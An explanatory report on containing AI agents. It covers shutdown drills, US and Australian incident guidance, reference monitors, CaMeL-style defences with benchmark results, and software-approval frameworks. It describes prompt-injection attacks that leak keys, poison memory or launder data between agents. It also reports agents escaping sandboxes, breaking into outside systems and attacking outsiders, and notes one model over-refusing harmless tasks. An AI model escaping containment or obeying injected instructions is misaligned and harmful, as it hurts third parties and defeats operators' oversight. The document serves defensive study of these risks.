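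For the patch installer, the decision tree might be short. If the agent has touched only laptops, the operator cuts it off at once, because a day without patches does little harm. If it is halfway through updating a server, the operator first checks whether stopping would leave the server unable to start. For such cases, the joint guide recommends designing agents to keep some functions when others fail, and keeping older versions of the system that the operator can restore.

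In its November guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate advises testing shutdown procedures as well as documenting them. The advice is for test environments, but production teams can easily follow it too. A team could start a harmless agent, order it to stop and time how long the last session takes to close. If an agent takes 100 actions a minute and the team needs 12 minutes to stop it, the agent can take 1,200 more actions in that time. The team may also discover a forgotten key during the drill, or find that the only person who knows the procedure is away.

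### American guidance for rogue agents

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published practices for incidents in which an agent goes wrong without an attacker. The documents use the term "super intelligence" (SI), which the US government now prefers to AI. They define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this definition. An unauthorised payment or movement of a machine could also fit, because the agencies include financial transactions and physical equipment. They also define a near-miss as an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident without becoming one.

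Older guidance contained less about AI as the cause of an incident. NIST first published SP 800-61, its main guide to handling cyber incidents, in 2004 and last revised it in 2025. In May, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) discussed possible changes for incidents involving AI, including cases where an AI system is the victim or helps someone deceive others. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) noted that the US government's AI Action Plan had already called for adding AI to existing incident-response practice to minimise the damage failures do to critical services.

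The October document contains ten voluntary practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Put technical controls in place; prepare the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; mitigate and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work |
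| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

The preparations include drills, a scale for rating the severity of incidents and partnerships with independent auditors. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small organisations, including METR, for outside testing and should work with established security firms. The agencies also want companies to give agents clear instructions about each task's scope and any limits. The simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that such instructions help but are not enough.

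Under the agencies' definition, if an attacker's hidden instruction makes an agent steal data, the action counts as instructed, so it is not a control incident. This distinction is useful for research into why agents misbehave, but a security team that sees an agent copying files at night won't know the cause. The team should cut the same connections in either case and classify the incident later.

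The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to those that deploy them. The NSA (2026) recommends them more widely, calling the document particularly crucial for people who defend national security systems in the Department of War and the companies that supply it. The intended readers therefore include defence contractors that have never trained a model.

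The TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the document leaves the organisations that agents break into "dangerously exposed". The criticism is partly unfair, because one of the ten practices is about coordinating with affected parties. The agencies also tell companies to create a channel for outsiders to report incidents.

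But outsiders can only report an intrusion they have noticed, and neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to contact in July had noticed theirs. According to Johnson, many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer, so there could be many more victims who don't know. They depend on the AI company to search its records, recognise what its agent did and tell them. The practices are voluntary, so they don't entitle victims to any of this.

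A useful warning would need to state when the agent got in, which accounts it used, what it copied or changed, and whether any stolen credentials still work. The AI company's transcripts may contain all of this, but the victim may have only a few unexplained logins in a log that is deleted after 30 days. If the warning arrives two months late, the victim may no longer have its own evidence.

On 3 December, Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reported that CISA had issued guidance on defensive measures as government agencies and critical infrastructure faced more attacks that use AI. A water company that finds an agent in its network can't easily tell whether a criminal sent it or it strayed from a laboratory's test. In either case, the company should isolate the affected machines and cancel the stolen credentials. If the agent did come from a test,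 the company will also want to be able to telephone someone at the laboratory who has the authority to switch it off.

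## Treating the model as an untrusted part of a secure system

Narrow accounts, sandboxes and approval checks all work from outside the model. They rely on the principle that a computer system can be secure even if it contains untrusted parts, as long as something outside those parts enforces the rules. This principle is much older than AI agents.

### The reference monitor

A program on a laptop can't read the disk directly. To open a file, it has to send a request to the operating system, which checks the user's permissions and either opens the file or refuses. The check is the same whether the program is working as intended, faulty or infected.

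In a 1972 study of computer security for the US Air Force, James Anderson called the part that makes such checks a reference monitor. It must check every request, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. The policy decision point in a zero trust network is a later version of the same idea.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, describes an attack on an agent without such protection. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it made an exception for "ping", which tests whether another computer responds. Instructions hidden in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and, without needing approval, leak them through the address lookup that ping performs.

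Another attack exploited a failure to meet the second requirement, resistance to tampering. A malicious web page or document could write instructions into the memory that ChatGPT's Mac app used to store its user's preferences. Those instructions made the app send the user's later conversations to the attacker.

Requiring a monitor to be small rules out some popular designs. A rule that refuses any order above $500 takes a few lines of code, and a tester can check it on both sides of the limit. Testers can't check a second language model this way. The paper argues that a model can't serve as the reference monitor because nobody can prove that it will apply the intended policy every time.

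### The model as a process

An operating system doesn't trust a process (a running program) by default. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model in an agent the same way. The model sends tool calls to the harness much as a process sends requests to the operating system. In both cases, trusted software outside the process or model should decide whether to allow the action.

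The paper gives two reasons for checking a model's requests from outside instead of relying on the model to resist attacks. First, researchers spent years trying to make image-recognition models resist deliberately misleading pictures, but attackers kept finding ways around the defences, and the same has happened with language models. Second, an outside check works whatever the cause of a bad request. A hidden instruction, a mistake and a model's own misplaced goal can all produce the same tool call, and the monitor refuses it each time.

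Treating the model as untrusted shifts trust to the operating system, the sandbox, the monitor and the policy. These must all work correctly and withstand attacks by the model itself, which is a demanding standard given the escapes of 2026. Critics object that a capable enough agent will always find a vulnerability.

The paper replies that OpenAI's containment in July was incomplete. The sandboxes blocked direct internet connections, but a shared package service could make internet requests for the agents, so they used it as a confused deputy. This reply is only partly convincing, because after any escape anyone can say the principles were applied badly. The paper accepts that containment is hard to build when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

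A stronger argument for this approach is that when a company removes a permission, everything the old policy prohibited stays prohibited, as long as the enforcement still works. A new model, by contrast, can behave worse than the one it replaces. In simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Separating reading from acting

A monitor around the whole agent can still be too coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can put confidential data in a plausible message and send it. To stop this, designers have to divide the agent itself into parts.

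In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed using two language models. One plans the work and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on this design and adds a way to track data.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a small office job. A user wants the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm". CaMeL handles the request like this:

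1. The planning model receives the user's request and a list of tools, but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program with three steps: read the channel, extract Bob's address and send the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first step and stores the chat messages where the planning model can't read them.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to the reading model, which has to return an email address in a fixed format.
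4. The interpreter stores the address with a label showing that it came from an untrusted source.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy that checks the labels on the recipient and the message. It then sends the message or refuses.

Suppose an attacker posts a message in the channel with an instruction to send them the payroll file. The reading model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for opening or sending files. The planning model wrote the program without receiving the attacker's message, and none of the program's steps involves payroll. This protection, called control-flow integrity, prevents outside data from adding new actions to the plan.

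The attacker can still get the reading model to return a false address. A stranger would then learn about a meeting at three o'clock, which is fairly harmless. Sending a stranger a contract would be much worse, so CaMeL also needs the labels.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and updates it whenever a program combines or changes the data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the standard rule. If a program makes z from x and y, the label of z is

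ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The symbol ⊔ means a label at least as restrictive as both originals. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is therefore untrusted, or "tainted". For confidential data, the label can list who may read the data, and combining two labels keeps only the names on both lists. If a buyer, a manager and a lawyer may read a contract, and the manager, the lawyer and an auditor may read a budget, only the manager and the lawyer may read a summary of both.

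According to Kolluri and colleagues, two policies cover most cases. An agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. Neither policy depends on recognising a suspicious message. A false email address can look ordinary, so what matters is who supplied it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions, also says that untrusted data can cause harm through its influence as well as its content.

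In the example with Bob, a policy requiring a trusted recipient would block the message even if nobody had tampered with the channel. The company could avoid this by keeping addresses in a staff directory that outsiders can't edit and having the agent look Bob up there. Much of the work of adopting such a system is probably finding trusted sources for data that agents currently take from wherever they can.

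### What the protection costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, with attacks hidden in the data. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model, with and without CaMeL. They switched off CaMeL's data policies, so the results show only the effect of separating reading from acting.

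| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but it also reduced the number of tasks completed, by about half for GPT-4.1 and about a seventh for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembles an attack, which partly explains its low scores. On the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, CaMeL lowered its completion rate only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

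How much performance drops also depends on the task. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 112 industrial maintenance tasks, such as finding which sensors on a chiller could reveal an overheating compressor, and GPT-5.5's score fell only from 87.5% to 82.1%.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model has to write its program before any data arrives. If a search result shows that the job needs an extra step, an ordinary agent can add one, but CaMeL can't. In some maintenance tasks, an agent couldn't get data for the requested equipment or dates and returned data for something similar. The program was already written, so it carried on with the wrong data. An engineer could easily miss the error in a finished report.

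Other researchers who reran CaMeL on AgentDojo found equally strong protection and few completed tasks. *Kairos* (2026) tested CaMeL with its data policies switched on, using two models. Attacks succeeded 0.2% and 0.4% of the time, and the agents completed about 41% and 37% of tasks while under attack. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59 and also let few attacks through. These tests used different set-ups, so the differences in their results are weak evidence of which system is best.

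CaMeL may still be worth its drawbacks with GPT-5.5, even though no attack in the benchmark succeeded without it. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, while real attackers adapt, and in the 2026 prompt injection contest at least one attack succeeded against every model. CaMeL's main protection doesn't depend on which attacks the testers tried, because an instruction that never reaches the planning model can't change its plan, however persuasive it is.

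### Protected agents that pass on an attack

This protection can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. In the applicant database, they hid an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

The database agent and the coordinator both handled the hidden text as untrusted data, and their plans didn't change. The coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treats a request from the coordinator as a trusted instruction, so its planning model read the attacker's text and added an email to the outside address. The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because the data loses its untrusted label when it passes between agents.

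Their solution separates each request's instruction from its data, which the receiving agent's planning model can't read. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains a tool's output. With this change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%. Buying several secure agents therefore doesn't give a company a secure team, so it should ask suppliers what happens to the labels when one agent calls another.

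### Designs that recover some of the lost work

Several designs from 2026 try to reduce the drawbacks of this protection. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, think the usual comparison between protected and unprotected agents is unfair, because it gives the protected agent no human help but scores the unprotected agent as if someone had approved all its actions. Many real agents already ask for approval before a consequential action. The researchers' agent, Prudentia, plans its actions around the security policies, so it needs to ask less often.

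With OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone, compared with 24.3% for an agent that sought approval for every consequential action. Fewer requests could also reduce approval fatigue.

Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once and the agent can then do all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but each endorsement matters more, because if the user misses a hidden eleventh job, the agent will treat that as trusted too.

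*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses a programming language to enforce the rules. In its system, ELBA, the model writes programs in Haskell, where a program's type specifies what effects it can have on the outside world. Before a program runs, a checker rejects it if its type allows more than the task permits. Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets the model read data and then decide what to do next, but the model loses privileges when it reads something untrusted.

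To simulate the worst case, Zhou and colleagues forced any sub-agent that received an attacker's instruction to follow it. None of the 735 attacks on each of four models succeeded with the policies on, compared with up to 42% without them. The policies also reduced the number of tasks Claude Opus 4.7 completed from 523 to 351 out of 735. In a comparison limited to 21 messaging tasks, ELBA completed roughly twice as many as CaMeL when both enforced their policies.

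*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) also relies on a typed language. Its system completes about as many tasks as CaMeL but does not use separate models for planning and reading.

Other rules concern the order of actions. The CaMeLoT system of Nikolaou and colleagues, two of whom work at Norway's defence research establishment, checks CaMeL's whole plan against these rules before the first step runs. It can require approval from the incident response team before the agent disconnects a computer, or require the agent to close every incident ticket it opens. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planning model where, so that the model can write a better plan.

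In a simulated security centre, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL was not built to express, so the score reflects a difference in purpose more than in quality. In a follow-up test closer to everyday work, a user in a hurry told the agent to skip the approval and disconnect a workstation. CaMeL let the plan through because there was no attacker and no tainted data, but CaMeLoT stopped it.

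Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the planning model has to prepare for every window and pop-up that might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that plans for this work needed an average of about 41 tool calls, compared with five in AgentDojo. With one attempt at each task, their protected agent kept 28% of the performance of an unprotected agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and with five attempts it kept up to 57%.

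### Where the comparison with ordinary software fails

A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer only has to list its permissions once. An agent may get a different job every few minutes, and the permissions it needs can change partway through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes writing rules for such open-ended work as an unsolved problem. A manager can tell staff not to share sensitive data, but a monitor needs an exact definition of "sensitive". A language model could translate the manager's instruction into a formal rule, but the monitor would then reliably enforce any mistake in the translation.

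A second difference is that ordinary computers can keep instructions and data apart. A processor can mark a section of memory for storing data or for running code, but not both, which stops many attacks that disguise code as data. A language model takes in both as one stream of text. Separating them completely would also make agents less useful, because an agent that installs patches may need to follow the steps in a supplier's manual.

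Labels are hard to apply for the same reason. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced its answer, so the safe choice is to give the answer the labels of everything the model read. After a few steps, almost all the agent's data may be labelled untrusted and secret, and the policies block nearly everything. The position paper suggests measuring influence instead, for example by removing one document and checking whether the agent's action changes, but this is still a research idea.

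The third difference is that an agent can do harm with a permitted action. Suppose the patch installer's plan is to install an update on Sunday, or today if the supplier's website marks it as urgent. An attacker who removes the urgent notice can leave a known weakness open until Sunday. The attacker has only influenced the choice between two steps in the approved plan. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering", and such attacks got past both of the extra checks they tried.

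CaMeL's labels may not reveal the problem either. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that other researchers found a flaw in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks conditions. In the example, the planning model wrote "Sunday" itself, so the word can keep its trusted label even though the attacker caused it to stay.

Even without an attacker, a model can take a wrong action that complies with every policy, because it misread a request or invented a fact. Kolluri and colleagues accept that their method can replace human approval only as protection against attacks, not against these errors. A company would still need a person to check an unusually large purchase, even if all the data behind it came from trusted sources.

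### Why better models still matter

Improving the model helps with the weaknesses that outside controls handle worst. A monitor can enforce a $500 limit, but it can't check whether the office needs 40 more chairs. A careful model might detect that the last order was a week ago. Better models also lose less work to the protection, since the strongest ones in the AgentDojo tests generally lost fewer tasks under CaMeL.

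The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners object to relying on the model alone. In their joint guide, they warn that agents inherit the weaknesses of their language models and may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their goals. An agent may therefore ignore an instruction such as "never delete logs", and only a control outside the model can enforce it.

Training a model to resist attacks also gives a customer little it can verify. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers who adapted their methods defeated a combination of two such defences every time. Even if a supplier trains the model against those attacks, the customer can't know which new ones will work.

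A water company could therefore use a well-trained model and still enforce its most important rules outside the model. A design like CaMeL would suit an agent that installs patches, because the steps are much the same every week and the planning model can write them in advance. It would be a poor fit for an agent that investigates strange alerts, because each finding determines the next step. The company could give that agent broad read access but no power to change anything, and have an analyst decide whether to disconnect a machine.

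## AI agents under existing rules for software approval and supply chains

Most organisations that adopt an AI agent already have rules for approving software, and the joint guide recommends applying those rules to agents. It treats AI systems as IT systems because they run on ordinary software and hardware and communicate over networks, and it therefore places AI security within established cyber security frameworks. This lets security teams use methods they already know, such as access management and incident response, and prevents anyone from exempting an agent from the usual checks by calling it AI.

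In the guide, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also caution that governance mechanisms for people "do not always translate effectively to autonomous AI agents" and that the relevant standards are immature. How well agents fit into existing frameworks depends on what each framework checks, and most are designed for software that does the same job in the same way every day.

### Authorisation to operate

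An authorisation to operate (ATO) is a named official's formal acceptance of the risk of running a system on a government network. US agencies reach this decision through the Risk Management Framework (RMF), which has seven steps. Staff prepare, categorise the system by how much harm a breach would cause, select security controls, put them in place and assess whether they work. If the official then authorises the system, staff monitor it for as long as it runs.

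This process would catch many badly designed agents. A team seeking approval for the patch installer would have to describe the agent's connections and its write access to every machine, and an assessor could ask why that access included the firewall logs. The official who signs the approval also has a personal reason to read the team's answer.

In its guide to managing cyber risk in AI systems, the US Department of Defense states that these systems need assessment and authorisation like any other system (DoD, 2025). Military organisations may adapt the controls to a particular AI system, but they may not skip steps or accept unmanageable risks. They must record any deviation in the system's security plan, so that the official who decides whether to authorise the system knows about it beforehand.

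The weakness of an ATO is that the official approves the system the assessors examined, and an agent may soon differ from that system. Suppose a supplier changes an agent's model four times a year and its harness every month, and each of its ten tools changes twice a year. The agent would then change 4 + 12 + 20 = 36 times a year, or 108 times over a three-year authorisation. DoD's guide acknowledges that AI systems may change while in use, and recommends reviewing the information they produce at least at every reauthorisation. But an agent's behaviour can change even without an update, because it also depends on what the agent reads. For example, a patch installer that passes its assessment can behave differently the next day if it reads a malicious document.

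The military is moving towards continuous authorisation, which relies more on constant monitoring than on periodic reviews. In September 2025 the Department of War announced a new risk management construct that aims for a "constant ATO posture". The construct replaces the RMF, according to MeriTalk's *DoD unveils new cybersecurity risk management construct*, but the changeover looks incomplete. The Department of War's *Policies & Relevant Documents* page still lists the RMF instruction along with memos on continuous authorisation, and CDAO, the military's AI office, refers AI projects to both.

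Continuous monitoring can detect a new model version or an unusual connection within minutes, but someone still has to decide whether the new version behaves acceptably. One solution is for the authorising official to approve limits on the agent, such as which accounts it may use and which machines it may change. A new model could then go into service after passing a fixed set of tests, while any new tool or permission would need the official's approval.

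### A control catalogue without an agent edition

US agencies choose their controls from a catalogue, NIST's SP 800-53. Many of these controls suit AI agents without change. For example, AC-6 requires least privilege, and AU-9 protects audit records from unauthorised deletion. Either would have stopped the patch installer from deleting the firewall logs if the company had applied it properly.

Other controls are harder to interpret. CM-3 requires an organisation to review changes to a system's configuration. An agent might write a note in its memory that changes how it handles servers next week, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as a configuration change. If it does, someone may have to review hundreds of notes a day. If it doesn't, the agent can gradually alter its own behaviour without review.

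An overlay is meant to settle such questions. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls and guidance that adapt a standard baseline. NIST has proposed five for AI, including one for single agents and one for systems with several agents. ExecutiveGov reports that the concept paper's examples include a workplace assistant that creates calendar entries, a very different task from patching servers.

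NIST's control overlays for AI agents are not ready. NIST had aimed to publish the first draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By 20 October 2026, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (NIST, 2025) offered only an outline from January for predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify. The broader *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, but it is a preliminary draft.

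An agency that wants to approve an agent now has to interpret the catalogue for itself, and two agencies may reach different conclusions about the same product. Agencies need not wait for an overlay to apply basic controls, such as removing an agent's access to logs.

### The Australian manual and the European standard

The Australian Signals Directorate maintains its own catalogue, the Information Security Manual (ISM), and updates it regularly. Under the manual's process, which resembles the American one, an organisation defines its system, selects and implements controls, has them assessed, obtains authorisation and monitors the system. This process would catch the same badly designed agents and has the same difficulty with an agent that changes after approval.

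ETSI EN 304 223, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, sets baseline security requirements specifically for AI models and systems. It was developed from a voluntary British code of practice, and its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. The joint guide lists version 2.1.1 as further reading.

Two of the requirements suit agents particularly well. Organisations must limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs to function, and must assess the risk of granting them. Developers must treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. The second requirement fills part of the gap in the ATO process, because a supplier that replaces an agent's model can't rely on earlier test results.

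Suppliers and customers could disagree about which updates count as major under the standard. A supplier could describe a new model as a routine improvement, while a customer finds that the agent now handles failed installations quite differently. The customer can avoid this dispute by defining a major update in the contract, for example as any change of model, standing instructions or tools. The standard also requires monitoring of the system's behaviour, but the operator must decide how many wrong actions to tolerate.

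### Software that is critical because of its access

The closest official equivalent to a "high-risk component" dates from 2021. After an executive order on cyber security, NIST defined a class of critical software for US government agencies. According to NIST's *critical software*, a program belongs to the class if it, or a component it directly depends on, has at least one of these attributes:

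- Its makers designed it to run with elevated privilege or to manage privileges.
- It has direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources.
- Its purpose is to control access to data or operational technology.
- It performs a function critical to trust.
- It operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

This definition depends mainly on access, whereas the EU's AI Act classifies systems by use. A patch installer with administrator rights and a help-desk agent that changes other accounts' privileges both meet the first criterion. A sandboxed summariser that can read only one folder probably meets none of the criteria.

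The consequences also resemble the joint guide's advice. NIST's *Security Measures for “EO-Critical Software” Use Under Executive Order (EO) 14028* (2021) records that the order called for least privilege, network segmentation and proper configuration, and that it told the White House budget office to require agencies to comply. For privileged agents in the US government, some of the most important advice of 2026 therefore repeats measures that agencies should have had in place for years.

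The definition fits general-purpose agents less well, because its first criterion concerns what a program's makers designed it to do. A supplier may design an agent for ordinary office work, and a customer may then connect it to an administrator account. The customer should treat that installation as critical, however the supplier describes the product.

The criteria also do not include autonomy or exposure to untrusted input. A backup program and an agent with identical rights over a server could receive the same classification, even though the backup program follows a fixed schedule and the agent might change its plans after reading a stranger's email. The definition therefore works well for finding agents that need strict controls, but poorly for deciding how strict those controls should be.

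### Secure development

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) describes how developers should build software, including how to protect source code, test for weaknesses and fix them. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* describes a supplement that adds practices for developing AI models. In December 2025, NIST published a draft revision of the main framework, *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), which it planned to finish by 31 March 2026. The draft adds a practice on reliable software updates, which matters for agents because one faulty update can change the behaviour of every customer's agent on the same day.

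Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry framework, has a narrower scope. Developers who follow it create provenance, a record of the source code and build system used to produce a file, and higher levels protect that record better against forgery. If a criminal replaces the patch installer's harness on a download site, the replacement won't match the record, so the customer can reject it. Provenance doesn't show whether the original code was good, and it doesn't protect against prompt injection, which happens after the software leaves the build system.

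The US government has relaxed its requirements for suppliers to provide evidence of secure development. From 2022, its agencies had to collect a signed form in which the supplier attested to following secure practices. Vought (2026), the director of the budget office, ended that policy in January with *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, calling its processes "unproven and burdensome". Agencies may still use the form. They must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and set their own assurance rules according to risk.

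Vought's objection has some merit for agents, since a form about development practices is little evidence of what an agent will do when given an impossible task. But without a common minimum requirement, one agency may demand evidence about an agent while another buys the same product without any.

In September, the Pentagon added rules for software that AI helps to write. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the Pentagon now considers AI-generated code "unverified input". The code must go through the same reviews and security tests as human-written code, and a person must approve changes to functions critical to safety or security. Developers remain fully accountable for the result.

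These rules work best for code that a team intends to keep. The instruction requires an explicit review before AI-generated code enters a codebase, but an agent that installs patches might write a short script, run it once and delete it. That script never enters a codebase, so it might run without review. The company can confine such scripts to a sandbox, or have the agent choose from scripts that staff have already reviewed.

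### Listing the parts of an agent

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a piece of software. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used library, a company can search its SBOMs to find the affected programs in minutes. The joint guide recommends consulting CISA's advice on SBOMs when buying agents, and keeping a registry of trusted components from outside suppliers.

The agencies warn that tools and agents may load new packages while they run, so an agent's SBOM can become incomplete. An SBOM made at purchase would not include a malicious package, like the one Claude Mythos 5 published, that the agent downloaded later. Vought's memo partly addresses this for cloud services by advising agencies that want an SBOM to request one that covers the environment in use, but that SBOM would also become incomplete when an agent downloaded another package.

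An ordinary SBOM may also list every library in an agent's harness but omit the parts that matter most: the model, the standing instructions and the sources that feed the agent's memory. The Pentagon's September instruction covers some of this for software development. Harper reports that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and keep this record with the other evidence "analogous to the SBOM".

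Governments are also working on AI versions of the SBOM. The joint guide refers readers to a shared G7 vision, and PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, the Department of Defense, and the Private Sector/Government Contracting* reports that CISA and its G7 partners have released guidance. A useful list for an agent would give the exact version of the model and each tool, and include a copy of the standing instructions. If the supplier hosts the model and identifies it only as "latest", the customer can't tell from the list when the model changes.

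Even a complete software bill of materials (SBOM) would list an agent's parts without describing its behaviour. Replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra might change only one line, even though the newer model attacked outsiders more often in simulated tests. That change is mainly useful as a signal to test the agent again.

### Allowlists and attestation

Application allowlisting prevents a computer from running any program that isn't on an approved list. Australia's ISM calls this application control and applies it to scripts and installers as well as ordinary programs. In the joint guide, the agencies recommend a similar rule, limiting agents to approved tools and versions that the organisation regularly verifies as secure.

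Restricting an agent to a list of approved tools is a good defence against "squatting", in which attackers publish malicious tools under names close to those of real ones. An agent looking for a tool called "patch-checker" might otherwise pick "patch-checker-pro" from an unknown publisher. The list has to identify tools by more than their names, for example by the publisher's signature or by a hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file).

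Allowlisting is much weaker when the approved tools are general-purpose. If the list includes Python, an agent can write a new program and run it with the approved interpreter. For the agent that installs patches, the company could remove Python and the command line and provide a single tool that installs a numbered patch on a named machine. A programming agent can't work under that restriction, so the company has to rely on the sandbox to contain it.

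In the joint guide, "attestation" means a technical check, not the form that suppliers used to sign for the US government. Agents should prove cryptographically that they "are running expected and unmodified code". In a typical design, a security chip records a hash of the software as it starts and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. Another computer compares the hash with the expected value and gives the agent its credentials only if the two match.

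This check would detect changes to the patch installer's harness. It wouldn't detect a hidden instruction in a supplier's manual, because the instruction changes the text the model reads, not the code. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, a check on the customer's machine can't cover the model either. The agencies also recommend integrity checks on task definitions and constraints, which would detect an attacker deleting the words "approved patches only". These checks can't ensure that incoming documents are safe, because a document can be malicious without having been altered.

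Three problems with the patch installer show how these checks differ. In the first, somebody adds a malicious tool with a familiar name. In the second, the supplier replaces the hosted model. In the third, a supplier's genuine manual contains a hidden instruction.

| Check | Malicious tool | New hosted model | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation to operate | Catches it if new tools need approval | Catches it if a new model triggers a review | Misses it, but approved limits reduce the harm |
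| SBOM | Reveals it if the list is current | Reveals the change if the supplier reports versions | Misses it |
| Provenance | Can reveal an unexpected origin | Usually unavailable to the customer | Misses it |
| Allowlist | Blocks it | Misses it | Blocks only unapproved programs |
| Cryptographic attestation | Reveals it if the check covers tools | Misses it unless the supplier's computers also attest | Misses it |
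| Least privilege | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |

The supply-chain checks give strong protection against malicious tools but almost none against hidden instructions. An organisation needs protection against both, but a supplier can produce certificates, signatures and component lists much more easily than evidence about how an agent behaves. A buyer might therefore receive a lot of documentation with almost no information about the agent's most likely failures.

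### A precedent from the web

The US military faced a similar problem with mobile code, which consists of small programs that a computer downloads and runs without the user installing them. Web pages and emails often contained such programs, and nobody could inspect each one. DoD (2006) therefore sorted the underlying technologies by the access they allowed:

| Category | Access to the computer | Rule |
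|---|---|---|
| 1A | Uncontrolled, but the technology can block unsigned code | Allowed with a trusted signature |
| 1X | Uncontrolled, and the technology can't block unsigned code selectively | Banned |
| 2 | Broad, but under the control of a security policy | Allowed in a restricted environment, or from a trusted source over a protected connection |
| 3 | Limited, with no uncontrolled access | Allowed |
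| Emerging | Not yet assessed | Banned until assessed |

The NSA assessed the risks, and the military's IT agency assigned the categories. The instruction defined a "mobile agent" as autonomous, intelligent code that moves between machines and decides when and where to go.

The commands an AI agent receives from a hosted model are close to being mobile code, although an agent that a company deliberately installs is not. The model writes a script on a supplier's server, and the harness receives it over the network and runs it locally without anyone installing or starting it by hand. Signing the script would help little, because the signature would prove only which model wrote it.

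DoD's rule for restricted environments transfers much better to AI agents. It allowed unsigned Category 2 code to run freely if the code couldn't reach local files, system settings or any network address except the server it came from, so nobody had to predict what the code would do. A summariser in a tight sandbox would fit this rule well, while an agent that runs with all of its user's permissions looks more like Category 1.

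Classifying technologies instead of individual programs also made sense. The classification depended on what a browser would let any downloaded program do, and a company can classify an agent's harness by what it lets any model do. If the harness lets the model apply only approved patches on office laptops, its category can stay the same when the supplier changes the model.

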